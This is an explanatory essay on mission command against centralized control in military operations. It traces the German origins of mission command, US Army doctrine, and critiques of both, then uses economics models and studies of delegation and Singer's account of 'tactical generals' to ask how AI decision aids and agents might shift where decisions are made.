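# Mission command and centralized control in military operations that use AI

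## What mission command and detailed command are

Mission command is a way of directing military forces in which a superior states the task and its purpose and the subordinate chooses the method. Under detailed command, the superior also prescribes how, when and where the subordinate acts. Armies generally mix the two, and the mix depends on the kind of operation and the echelon (a level in the chain of command, such as company, battalion or division). The armies of the English-speaking world have widely adopted mission command, which comes largely from Auftragstaktik, a practice of the Prussian and later German army.

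Artificial intelligence gives armies reason to reconsider how much to leave to subordinates. It lets a headquarters see and direct more from a distance, and it may also replace subordinates with machines. How much an army delegates affects how well it fights and how easily it can halt an attack already under way.

### One order, written twice

Suppose a battalion has to take a town by noon. An enemy reserve to the north can reach the town by only one road, which runs below Hill 60. The battalion commander gives the hill to B Company, about a hundred soldiers under a captain. (The units, places and times are invented.) As a detailed order, the captain's instructions might read:

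> B Company leaves its assembly area at 0500 and moves in column along the valley road, 1 Platoon leading. It crosses the river by the stone bridge at 0540. Artillery fires on Hill 60 from 0550 to 0600. At 0600 the company attacks the hill from the south, 1 Platoon on the left, 2 Platoon on the right, 3 Platoon in reserve. It halts on the crest, reports, and waits for orders.

As a task with its purpose, they might read:

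> B Company takes Hill 60 by 0630 and holds it until noon, to keep the enemy reserve away from the town while the rest of the battalion captures it. Artillery is on call from 0550. The railway is the boundary with C Company.

At 0535 the captain reaches the river and finds that the enemy has blown the bridge. Under the detailed order, he cannot carry out his instruction and has no authority to substitute another, so he reports and waits. He also doesn't know from the order that the purpose of the attack is to close the road to the town. If the radio works, waiting may be the best thing he could do, because the battalion staff may know of a ford two kilometres downstream, and they can hold the artillery until the company is across. If the radio is dead, the guns fire on schedule, nobody attacks, and the road stays open.

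Under the second order, he can look for the ford himself and call for the guns when he is ready. If there is no ford, he might still be able to close the road with anti-tank missiles from the near bank, without anyone going onto Hill 60. But he could also make a serious mistake, because from the river bank he may not know that C Company is already using the ford, or that the brigade wants the hill for tomorrow's attack.

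These choices differ in how far they stray from the order. In *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, the German officer Sonnenberger (2015) sorts them by the conditions that German practice attaches to each. Finding another way across is a choice of method within the mission and needs no special justification. Covering the road from the near bank abandons the mission to serve the superior's intent. An officer may do that only if the situation has changed fundamentally and he lacks the time or means to ask. He must also judge that the superior would not have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. Sonnenberger adds a further case, not codified in German doctrine, in which the officer relies on professional judgement alone, for instance because an attack would wreck his unit for a gain far too small to justify the loss.

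AI could play two roles in this scene. An AI decision aid analyses, recommends or drafts, but a human decides. It might find the ford and leave the captain to choose whether to use it. An AI agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it, so it would be in the captain's position.

Stenson (2026) reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, which prepares the Army's manual on mission command, already use generative AI. The Army wants to use AI for much more than drafting. *How the Army Fights* (U.S. Army, 2026), guidance that the Army's vice chief of staff issued in October, states that robotics, autonomous systems and AI "must reach formations at scale".

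### The terms in US Army doctrine

The U.S. Army's governing text on mission command is Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 6-0, *Mission Command*, dated 31 July 2019. In October 2026, *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) still treated it as the codified doctrine. ADP 6-0 defines mission command as the Army's approach to command and control, which lets subordinates make decisions and decentralizes execution to a degree "appropriate to the situation". This qualifier is important to the arguments below.

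Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The Army wants commanders to write it themselves and to deliver it face to face where they can. An intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. Each intent must be consistent with that of the commander two levels up. In the example, the captain should therefore know the intent of both the battalion and brigade commanders. A captain who knew of tomorrow's attack would think harder before giving up the hill.

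Disciplined initiative is action a subordinate takes without new orders, within the commander's intent. It is disciplined because the subordinate follows the plan until it stops making sense. After that, the U.S. Army says subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use initiative. If there is time, the subordinate reports the new situation and recommends what to do. If he cannot reach his commander, or would lose an opportunity by asking, he must depart from his orders. Before he does, he considers whether the action serves the intent and whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. An officer who cannot decide between asking and acting should act, provided the action falls within the intent.

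Both terms appear among the seven principles that the Army says make mission command work: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The example of the blown bridge involves all seven. The captain has to be competent enough to improvise a river crossing. He has to trust that the battalion commander will back an honest mistake, and the battalion commander has to trust his judgement enough to leave him the choice. They need a shared understanding of the enemy and a common professional vocabulary, so that "hold" means the same thing at headquarters and on the hill. A mission order gives the result to be attained but not the method. It is a technique for writing ordinary orders and has no separate format. Risk acceptance means that the battalion commander knows some captains will choose badly and delegates anyway.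 The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

Mission command still leaves room for tight control. The Army expects commanders to control some operations closely because many units must act together in a short time. Its examples are breaches of obstacles, air assaults and "wet gap crossings", which are river crossings. A pursuit, or an advance to find the enemy, needs much less control. B Company's captain would be using his initiative if he waded his men across an undefended ford. If he needed boats, engineers and covering fire, a higher headquarters would probably control the crossing under American doctrine.

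### The German origins, and the quarrel over them

The introduction to the Army's 2019 manual traces mission command to Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. In its account, reformers concluded after the defeat that commanders on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and the German drill regulations of 1888 codified this idea. The manual dates Jena to 1809 instead of 1806 and calls the Franco-Prussian War "Franco-Russian". Historians of the German army also dispute other parts of the account.

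After 1806 Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau rebuilt the Prussian army, with a General Staff and higher education for officers. Sonnenberger traces Auftragstaktik back to their reforms by way of Carl von Clausewitz's theory of war. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, denies that it was a direct outcome of the reforms. Relying on Stephan Leistenschneider's study of the concept's origins, he begins his account in 1858, when Prince William became regent and issued a cabinet order against superiors who intervened too early. The prince wrote that such meddling killed the love of service and made it impossible to train officers in independence. Sonnenberger's own reading of the drill books tends to support the later date. The rules of 1812 gave skirmishers some room for judgement, but those of 1847, nearly twice as long, again prescribed mechanical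 forms, and he finds no real change until 1876, after the war with France.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, argued that situations in war change faster than orders can anticipate them, so a commander should order no more than is absolutely necessary. Under his 1869 instructions for the commanders of large units, the highest authority writes the shortest and most general order, and each level below adds the precision that the next one needs. Breech-loading rifles gave commanders another reason to delegate, because they forced infantry out of dense columns into loose lines. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* summarizes General Sigismund von Schlichting's argument that company officers could no longer tightly control such thin lines.

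His opponents, the "normal-tacticians", drew the opposite conclusion from the same rifles. Generals such as Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski held that a modern attack was too complicated to leave to dozens of junior officers. They argued that an army could concentrate its mass at the decisive place only if all of it drilled the same formations and the same control of fire. Stahel thinks the worry reasonable and notes that some German generals in the Second World War pursued their own operations on the pretext that they had been ordered to destroy the enemy.

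The 1888 regulations adopted Schlichting's position. They required a battalion commander to give his companies missions in battle and to override them only to correct an obvious misunderstanding or a mistake that could turn the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened officers who narrowed this freedom with forced retirement. The argument continued until the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, after which they wrote the principle into the 1906 regulations. These went further by obliging an officer to change or disobey an order that events had overtaken, and they made him responsible for the result. They also warned officers against letting a know-it-all manner replace obedience, but treated inaction as a worse fault than a wrong choice.

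Marco Sigg's study, as reported by Stahel, found little Auftragstaktik at the lower levels of three German divisions in the Second World War. Better radios and leading from the front let commanders direct their juniors closely. One training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive, so his findings may understate how much junior officers used Auftragstaktik in attack. Between the wars, officers had already argued in German military journals that radio was removing the friction that independence was supposed to overcome. Some people now make a similar argument about AI.

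Sigg found the reverse among senior commanders, who insisted on their freedom even when they used it against the intent of their orders. He blames ambition, rivalry and a habit of exaggerating what an offensive could achieve, which he found in every operation he examined. This is the more worrying of his findings for the question of stopping an attack, because the officers with the most latitude were the ones inclined to press on.

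### How the US Army took it up

The US Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 already warned that an order should not "trespass on the province of the subordinate". The modern doctrine of mission command has its roots in the 1980s. The 1982 edition of FM 100-5, the Army's field manual on operations, set out a doctrine called AirLand Battle, and Berntsen and colleagues find several building blocks of mission command in its emphasis on speed and decentralization. The Army was slower to decentralize command in practice. Burton (1986), an American major, compared FM 100-5 with Auftragstaktik in the monograph *Command and Control* to work out whether the Army's trouble with decentralized command came from its doctrine or its training.

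The 1993 edition of FM 100-5 defined commander's intent and required every soldier to know the intent of the commander two levels up. The term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003, with the manual FM 6-0. In April 2012 a white paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made mission command a priority for all the services. He argued that the side that makes appropriate decisions faster wins, and that mission command lets scattered formations perform "as if they were centrally coordinated".

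A month later the Army replaced FM 6-0 with *Mission Command* (2012), the first ADP 6-0. It went too far by using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and the equipment that supported it, and by dropping "command and control" altogether. In the 2019 edition, the Army reversed this and conceded that the new term had often meant the same as the old one in practice, and that stretching it had weakened it. Colonel Rich Creed, who ran the doctrine directorate, explained in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that soldiers and senior leaders had asked for what was distinctive about mission command to stand out again.

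### Two critiques and the defenders' reply

The two sharpest critiques of mission command appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*. In one of them, *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that Army officers start by assuming they should decentralize as much as possible and then ask how to command, when they should first decide where control belongs in the case at hand.

Their history is a useful corrective to the Prussian one. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple could not have functioned if the men in them had decided for themselves. In the age of the musket, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus often won by controlling their tactical units more tightly. The side that decides faster does not always win either, and Fabius Maximus saved Rome from Hannibal by refusing to be hurried.

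Hill and Niemi base their case on the distinction between situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, and situational understanding, which is knowing why and what to do about it. Sensors and networks make awareness easy to get, but understanding remains rare, and the person who has it may be a staff officer far from the fighting. Hill and Niemi would therefore give each decision to whoever best understands the situation and can still act in time, a scheme they call flexive command. Strategic risk and complex problems favour centralized control, while poor communications, fast-moving events and many simultaneous operations favour delegation. They expect automation to favour centralized control as well, because a commander close to a swarm of machines acting at machine speed could not intervene quickly enough to improve on what it was doing.

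Much of this is now official doctrine. Beyond the usual considerations of mission, enemy, terrain, troops, time and civilians, the U.S. Army lists ten more that should govern how tightly a commander controls subordinates, including risk, training, trust and legal ambiguity. The doctrine still leans towards delegation, since commanders are to allow the greatest freedom that acceptable risk permits. Flexive command also has a gap, because someone has to judge during a battle who understands the situation best. Its inventors partly admit this when they say that it offers few simple prescriptions. Senior officers with a live video feed may well conclude that they understand it best, as P. W. Singer's "tactical generals" did.

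In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lythgoe (2020) accepts that German Auftragstaktik worked but argues that its American admirers have remembered only half of it. His main example is General Heinz Guderian's crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing extensively, and the order of his 1st Panzer Division even included a matrix to synchronize the supporting fire. On 13 May three divisions attacked and only the 1st broke through. That night its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on without orders but within Guderian's intent, which left an infantry brigade in a narrow salient without tanks. When the French massed armour against it the next morning, Guderian raced back to the river and had his staff rush a tank regiment across. The regiment reached the decisive ridge just ahead of the French. Kirchner's initiative had created both the opportunity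 and the danger, and coordination from above prevented a defeat.

Lythgoe's other case is Israel. In 1956 Israeli brigades fought almost independently, guided by little more than mission orders and intent. Some did well and others did not, they failed to support one another, and many soldiers were killed by their own side's fire. In 1967 divisions and corps coordinated the brigades, with great success. Much else changed in those eleven years, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that coordination made the difference, but Israeli commanders concluded at the time that it had.

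Lythgoe also argues more generally that a commander bases his intent on a forecast, which combat makes obsolete just as it does a timetable. Unless commander and subordinate keep updating their common picture, their understanding of the situation will diverge while each believes he is following the plan. This matters for calling off an attack, because a subordinate who is out of contact can show flawless initiative in pursuing a purpose his commander has already dropped. Lythgoe's remedy is a repeating cycle in which the higher commander synchronizes and issues intent, subordinates act on their own initiative, and their reports let him synchronize again. He thinks the Army's commanders currently tend to control too much, not too little, because of distrust, aversion to risk and discomfort with uncertainty.

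Defenders of mission command say that critics caricature it. They describe Auftragstaktik as a professional culture in which officers earn latitude by mastering their trade, not a "free for all", as a contributor to Small Wars Journal puts it, or a licence for short or careless orders. They blame the failure on how the Army prepares its people. Donald Vandergriff, whose book the Modern War Institute's *Can Mission Command Actually Work* reviews, argues that the Army has spent too much on command technology and too little on educating junior leaders. An article in War Room, an Army War College publication, cites General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers, who found in 2019 that peacetime bureaucracy often conflicted with the doctrine. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* goes further, crediting Auftragstaktik with unrivalled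 speed and the utmost flexibility.

The claim of unrivalled speed conflicts with Sigg's findings, and the appeal to culture is hard to test, because any failure can be taken as proof that the army lacked the right culture. But if the defenders are right that mission command depends mostly on trust, competence and shared understanding, the same would apply to AI agents. Giving an agent a goal and a reason instead of a list of steps would supply two of the Army's seven principles, commander's intent and mission orders. The other five, which include trust, competence and shared understanding, would have to be established separately.

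## What delegation gains and what it loses

The captain of B Company knew the bridge was gone as soon as he reached the river. His battalion commander could learn this only from a report, but was better placed to know where C Company was and why the brigade wanted the hill. Delegation makes more use of the captain's knowledge and less of the commander's. It produces decisions that suit local conditions, but also some that misread the commander's intent and others that make sense for one unit but hinder its neighbours.

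Other organizations face the same trade-off when a distant supervisor works through people on the spot. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) groups armies with nuclear control rooms and air traffic control. Earlier research it reviews found that nuclear plant operators made two opposite mistakes. Some kept following a procedure by rote after it no longer fit the situation, and others abandoned the procedure without knowing enough to reach its goal. Detailed command tends to produce the first mistake, and delegation the second. Both matter because plans often go wrong. In a study of technicians working with an expert system, an early form of AI, the correct path to a solution departed from the planned one in 78 per cent of cases.

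### A simple model

A short calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It has four quantities:

- *V* is how much the best local action varies with circumstances, counted as the loss if everybody ignored those circumstances and followed the plan.
- *r* is the share of that variation that headquarters learns in time to act on.
- *m* is the loss from subordinates misreading their superior's intent.
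- *k* is the loss from poor coordination between subordinates who decide for themselves.

Under detailed command, headquarters adjusts its orders to whatever it has learned and misses the rest, so the army loses V(1 − r). Under delegation, subordinates adjust to everything they see, and the army loses m + k instead. Delegation is therefore better when

V(1 − r) > m + k.

Suppose V is 100, m is 20 and k is 30. The loss from delegation is then 50 regardless of what headquarters knows, and delegation is the better choice while r is below 0.5. The table starts with r just below 0.5 and changes the numbers from there.

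| Situation | r | m | k | Loss under detailed command | Loss under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Headquarters gets better sensors | 0.7 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| The enemy jams the links to headquarters | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Headquarters has better sensors and subordinates have AI decision aids | 0.7 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| The enemy jams all links, including those between subordinates | 0.1 | 30 | 65 | 90 | 95 |

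Better sensors favour centralized control, and so does AI that sorts what they collect, because r includes only what somebody at headquarters grasps in time. Jamming favours delegation, and AI can too. An aid that shows the captain where C Company is lowers k, and one that explains the purpose of the brigade order lowers m. Once the captains have such aids, delegation works better even though headquarters still learns 70 per cent of what matters. Which practice AI favours therefore depends on whether it improves r by more than it reduces m and k.

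The last row of the table doesn't fit the common view that bad communications call for delegation. If jamming also cuts the captains off from one another, they can't coordinate or ask what the superior meant. Sticking to a synchronized plan may then work slightly better than improvising.

The result also depends on V. If V were 40, delegation would lose to centralized control even if headquarters learned nothing. This fits the US Army's advice to control river crossings tightly and pursuits loosely. A staff can plan and rehearse much of a crossing, which keeps V low, and many units have to share a few crossing sites, which raises k.

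The model treats r as fixed, but r probably falls just when the army needs it. Shattuck and Woods point out that after a surprise, the supervisor depends on reports from the people who are busiest dealing with it, though a drone overhead can keep reporting while the captain is busy. The model also assumes that headquarters makes good use of what it learns. Because the model compares average losses, it is a poor guide for an army that mainly wants to avoid one particular disaster.

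### Biased managers and coordination

Economists have worked out a fuller version of the problem for firms. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions. Each division's manager privately knows his local conditions, θ, and somebody has to choose a decision, d, for each division. Division 1 loses

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

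The first term is the cost of a decision that doesn't suit local conditions, and the second is the cost of two decisions that don't suit each other. The number δ sets how much coordination matters. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profits and 1 − λ on the other's, so a λ of one half means no bias and a λ of 1 means he cares only about his own division. Headquarters cares equally about both divisions' profits, but it knows only what the managers tell it, and they can exaggerate freely.

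Alonso and colleagues prove that delegation can beat central control even when δ is large. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters forces more of a compromise between the divisions. Each manager responds by exaggerating more, to pull the compromise his way, and headquarters learns less. When the managers decide for themselves, a higher δ makes them more honest with each other, because both would suffer from a clash. If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), delegation beats central control for any finite δ above zero. Central control does better only if the managers are strongly biased and coordination is also important.

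In this model, r depends on how candid the managers are, and it is never low. By the paper's formulas, headquarters misses at most a seventh of the local variation. Delegation can still outperform centralized control, because managers with little bias coordinate well on their own.

Alonso and colleagues most often use General Motors as their example. Before 1918 its division managers took a share of their own division's profits, so they could gain by acting against the company's interests. Alfred Sloan, who ran the firm for many years, kept the divisions independent but set up committees where their engineers could exchange ideas. The company also introduced a bonus that rewarded managers for contributing to its overall profits as well as their division's.

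An officer's λ would be the weight he gives to his own unit's success, or his own reputation, over the wider operation. The ambitious and competitive German generals in Marco Sigg's study would have a high λ. On this model, an army should control such men closely whenever their formations depend on one another, or change what it promotes them for. The model leaves out the effect of live video, which lets headquarters check a subordinate's account without relying on his honesty.

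### Two technologies with opposite effects

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, explain delegation by how hard knowledge is to obtain. A century ago, they note, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking his government took too long, but faster communication has since taken most of that power away. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because computers give them the information.

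In their theory, subordinates deal with common problems themselves and pass the rare ones up. How many they pass up depends on how hard it is to learn to solve a problem and how hard it is to ask someone who already can. Information technology makes it easier to learn the answer, so subordinates make more decisions themselves, while communication technology makes it easier to ask, so they pass more decisions up.

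The theory also covers the span of control, which is the number of people one manager supervises. Suppose each subordinate brings the manager ten questions a day, and each question takes six minutes to answer. The manager can then supervise ten subordinates in a ten-hour day. If better information lets subordinates answer half of those questions themselves, the manager can supervise twenty. The effect of faster communication is less clear, because each question takes less time but subordinates ask more.

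Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Data on the technology each firm used came from a commercial database.

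The researchers looked at two kinds of software as examples of information technology, and at intranets as an example of communication technology. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gathers a firm's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one system that managers can consult. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software helps production workers solve technical problems.

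Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and about 0.19 less in firms with intranets, after adjustment for size, industry, country and other differences. In firms with design and manufacturing software, workers had more autonomy and their managers had more direct reports. Workers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but that result was not statistically significant.

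The most persuasive part is that the two technologies had opposite effects on plants' autonomy. Both should have increased it if they simply made it easier for plants to coordinate, and both should have reduced it if they mainly gave headquarters a better view of the plants.

The evidence on cause is weaker, because firms that already delegate may be the ones that buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore used telephone-line prices to predict which firms would adopt intranets, and predicted ERP adoption from distance to Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, began. Both tests supported the theory, but when the researchers ran them together, only the ERP result remained significant, and only at the 10 per cent level. They admit that their predictors are weaker than they would like. The effects are also modest. A 60 per cent increase in the use of ERP would raise the average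 plant manager's autonomy by about 0.04 standard deviations.

A video link from a platoon to a general is communication technology, and it could move decisions from the captain to his superiors, as the telegraph moved them from the ambassador to his government. A decision aid that runs on the captain's own tablet is closer to what the nurse has, because it helps him decide without asking a superior. If the aid runs on a distant server, he can use it only while the link holds, and headquarters can probably read his questions.

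### AI and the shape of hierarchies

AI can make it easier both for junior officers to solve problems themselves and for senior commanders to keep track of many units. A captain might ask a language model about an unfamiliar mine instead of calling an engineer officer, and the same model could summarize a hundred captains' reports in one page for the general. Recent theoretical work on firms doesn't settle whether more decisions would then be made by the captain or by the general.

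*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves, within its model, that AI never makes the best hierarchy deeper. If AI removes a level and the firm keeps the same number of line workers, the average manager has to supervise more people. With 1,000 line workers, each manager supervises an average of 10 people if there are three levels of supervision, and about 32 if there are two. Managers might then delegate more, since nobody can direct 32 people in detail, or AI might do the directing.

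*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) describes how that could happen. In its "sustained centralization" scenario, firms concentrate data and decisions at the core and train staff mainly to work with central AI systems and carry out those systems' decisions. Many employees lose autonomy. An army that took this path could have both fewer echelons and less delegation.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that spans of control will widen at first and then level off if the time needed to review each subordinate's important decisions stays the same. A general whose AI handled supply requests and movement tables could oversee more units, but only until the decisions that needed his own judgement filled his day. The paper proposes to test this by measuring review time in comparable organizations before and after they automate routine work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*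 (2026), which applies span of control to AI agents, adds that the right span depends on the task, because critical work may justify closer and more expensive oversight.

It is debatable how much of this theory applies to armies. Armies and businesses both have to coordinate dispersed units, and both depend on reports from people with their own interests. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a summary of the work by Alonso and colleagues for general readers, already connects the theory to government. It opens with the American debate after 11 September 2001 about putting a single director over the intelligence agencies.

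But armies, unlike firms, face an enemy who is trying to kill them. Shattuck and Woods list this intelligent opponent, who looks for weaknesses in the plan, as a feature of military command. The enemy raises V by creating situations that nobody planned for, and lowers r by jamming and deception. An army may lose its communications when it most needs them, while a firm can budget for its own. Most armies also fight rarely, so they have fewer chances to learn than firms, which trade every day.

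Bias also means something different in war, because a captain may have to sacrifice his soldiers, while a division manager may only have to give up some profit for the good of the firm. If an officer calls off an attack because it would wreck his unit for little gain, headquarters might find it hard to tell whether he is showing sound professional judgement or putting his own men first. The economic evidence is therefore a better guide to the direction of a technology's effect than to its size.

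### How often subordinates read intent correctly

Shattuck and Woods came close to observing the misreadings behind m in an experiment with four US Army battalions (two armoured, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry). They gave each battalion commander a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. His staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including his intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

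An investigator read all the orders and wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the enemy or some other obstacle kept the company from completing its mission, though it could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's written intent contained enough information to guide the company's choice.

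Each battalion commander first said how he would expect his captains to respond to two reports. The captains then read the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his intent, and former battalion commanders watched as neutral observers. Sixteen captains took part, for a total of 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 per cent, as a match. Shattuck and Woods thought six of these doubtful. In three, the captain stayed where he was, as his commander wanted, but only because he had misread the report. In the other three, the captain's decision differed substantially from his commander's, but the commander accepted it because the captain was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the count falls to 11, or 34 per cent.

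The stricter count rightly excludes the lucky matches, since a captain who gets the right answer by mistake can't be relied on to do so again. The other exclusions are harder to defend, because a commander is the best judge of his own intent and mission command is supposed to tolerate methods he would not have chosen. Excluding only the lucky matches gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent.

Captains who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's order and its statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Captains who did not match it generally did not mention the intent.

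The captains made other mistakes. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank as it moved. A few would not act without more information. Others failed to use information they had about the enemy, or understood a term such as "delay" differently from their commander. Some kept to their assigned mission although a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger aim at risk. These captains had a written statement of the plan's purpose but fell into scripted execution, carrying out the plan step by step without asking whether its purpose still held.

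Several of these errors come from poor tactics or poor attention, so the mismatch rate overstates how often captains misread intent. It also doesn't measure the consequences of a mismatch, and a captain's unexpected answer might have worked well in battle. Captain and commander read the same report, which rules out local knowledge as a reason for disagreement but also removes the main advantage of delegation.

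The sample is small. If the 32 episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 20 to 52 per cent for the strict count and about 36 to 69 per cent for the looser one. The true uncertainty is greater, because each captain answered twice and each battalion commander judged four captains. There is also no baseline for how often two experienced battalion commanders would have agreed with each other. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that issuing a statement of intent is enough to make subordinates act on it.

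Part of the problem was that the commanders in the experiment often filled their statements of intent with instructions on how to carry out the mission. Shattuck and Woods describe this as giving subordinates a path when they need a destination. If something unexpected blocks the path, a captain who knows the destination and the limits on how to reach it has room to find another way.

The psychologist Gary Klein found similar problems in 97 intent statements he collected for a study published in 1993. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure. One brigade commander who took pride in his statements wrote a long one that told each battalion what to do and where. Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission. He answered that if the battalion got its task wrong, another task force would not be able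 to get through, which was much closer to what an intent statement should contain. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* describes the same fault at company level, where observers at an Army training centre saw captains issue lengthy "intent" that was hard to tell from the plan itself.

Better wording may not be enough, because a commander leaves much of what he wants unsaid. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) call this implicit intent, and they tested a way to teach it in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*. The study involved 166 soldiers in 49 small teams. Each leader talked through two invented situations with his team, asked "what if" questions and discussed the reasoning behind the answers. After 45 to 75 minutes, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire about the leader's intent were closer to the leader's own, and 70 per cent of participants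 said they had learned something about it.

There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. Many of the teams were also made up of strangers with a leader chosen for the day, who had more to learn about one another than an established company would. If the gain is real, an hour's conversation can lower m, and it may lower it more than long acquaintance does. The captains in Shattuck and Woods's experiment had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer were no better at matching their commander's intent.

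## How networks draw senior commanders into tactical decisions

Captains often misread their commander's intent, and for most of military history the commander found out too late to correct them. Live video lets the commander see the mistake as it happens. P. W. Singer, who studied military robotics at the Brookings Institution, argued in *Tactical Generals* (2009) that American generals in Iraq and Afghanistan were using this ability to make decisions that belonged to captains and lieutenants. He called such an officer a "tactical general", reversing the term "strategic corporal", which refers to a junior soldier whose weapons and radio give his choices strategic effects.

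### Singer's argument

Senior commanders interfered in distant battles by telegraph and radio long before they had video. When American forces tried to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he "just turned the radios off". His superiors could not see the fight they were giving orders about, but a Predator drone sends the same picture simultaneously to its operator and to a headquarters thousands of miles away, where a general can take over the decision to fire. The number of drones supporting the US Army's V Corps also grew, from one when it invaded Iraq in 2003 to about 700 a few years later.

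A general has good reasons to step in, since he will have to answer for a strike that kills civilians and he knows his own intent best. Singer adds a less flattering motive, which he calls the "Super Bowl" effect. Generals have prepared for battle all their lives and often remember their years in the field as the best of their careers, so they don't want their rank to keep them out of a big battle.

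When generals want to inspect each situation for themselves, their juniors have to ask permission and wait. Four of Singer's interviewees called this "Mother, may I?" An Air Force officer in the Middle East told him that potentially lifesaving information "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

Singer thinks the army suffers in two ways when a general does a captain's job. Nobody does the general's job in the meantime, because a captain cannot take over questions of strategy and policy. The captain also loses practice at making decisions. A former commander of a Predator squadron worried about the lieutenant who learns that "the guys in the back are smarter" and later becomes a colonel or general himself, with the authority to make decisions but no experience of it. Even if the general's intervention saves a raid, the army might not notice the harm for twenty years.

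### The cases

Singer's best-known case is a four-star general he interviewed in December 2007. The general had spent two hours watching Predator video of a compound where two insurgent leaders were meeting. He saw other men go in and out with weapons, decided that any civilians inside must know what the place was for, ordered the strike, and chose the size of the bomb. He told the story proudly, as an example of taking personal responsibility, and Singer does not suggest that the strike went wrong.

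Other officers described being subject to this practice. A special operations captain was hunting an escaped insurgent when a brigadier general, four levels above him, radioed from Baghdad to tell him where to put individual soldiers. A battalion commander in Iraq received advice on positioning his units from four generals with twelve stars between them. In Afghanistan, a Marine officer got incompatible orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third only to patrol within five miles of his base. He chose to seize the town. An officer who gets conflicting orders from several superiors can also continue an attack that one of them has told him to stop, by choosing an order that allows it.

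In Operation Anaconda in 2002, the US 10th Mountain Division fought Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Khot valley in Afghanistan, and Predators sent video of the battle to bases and offices around the world. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, found the result "disruptive", because staffs from Tampa to the Pentagon rang his own staff with suggestions, and some wanted details for their generals' morning briefings. His division's fire-support coordinator, Major Louis Bello, said that the video tended to "seduce" commanders into neglecting whatever it did not show. American commanders also misread the video at one point, when they took al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans because the plan had put Americans there.

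In the invasion of Iraq the following year, General Tommy Franks followed his forces on a large electronic map. He saw several V Corps units with no Iraqi units near them, concluded that they were idle, and reportedly became furious with the commander of his land forces. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against bands of Saddam Fedayeen irregulars that were big enough to hurt the Americans but too small to have their own symbols on the map.

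The technology helped both commands know more, but they overestimated how much they knew. In terms of the delegation model, *r* (the share of local variation that headquarters learns in time) rose, but the commanders' estimate of it rose more.

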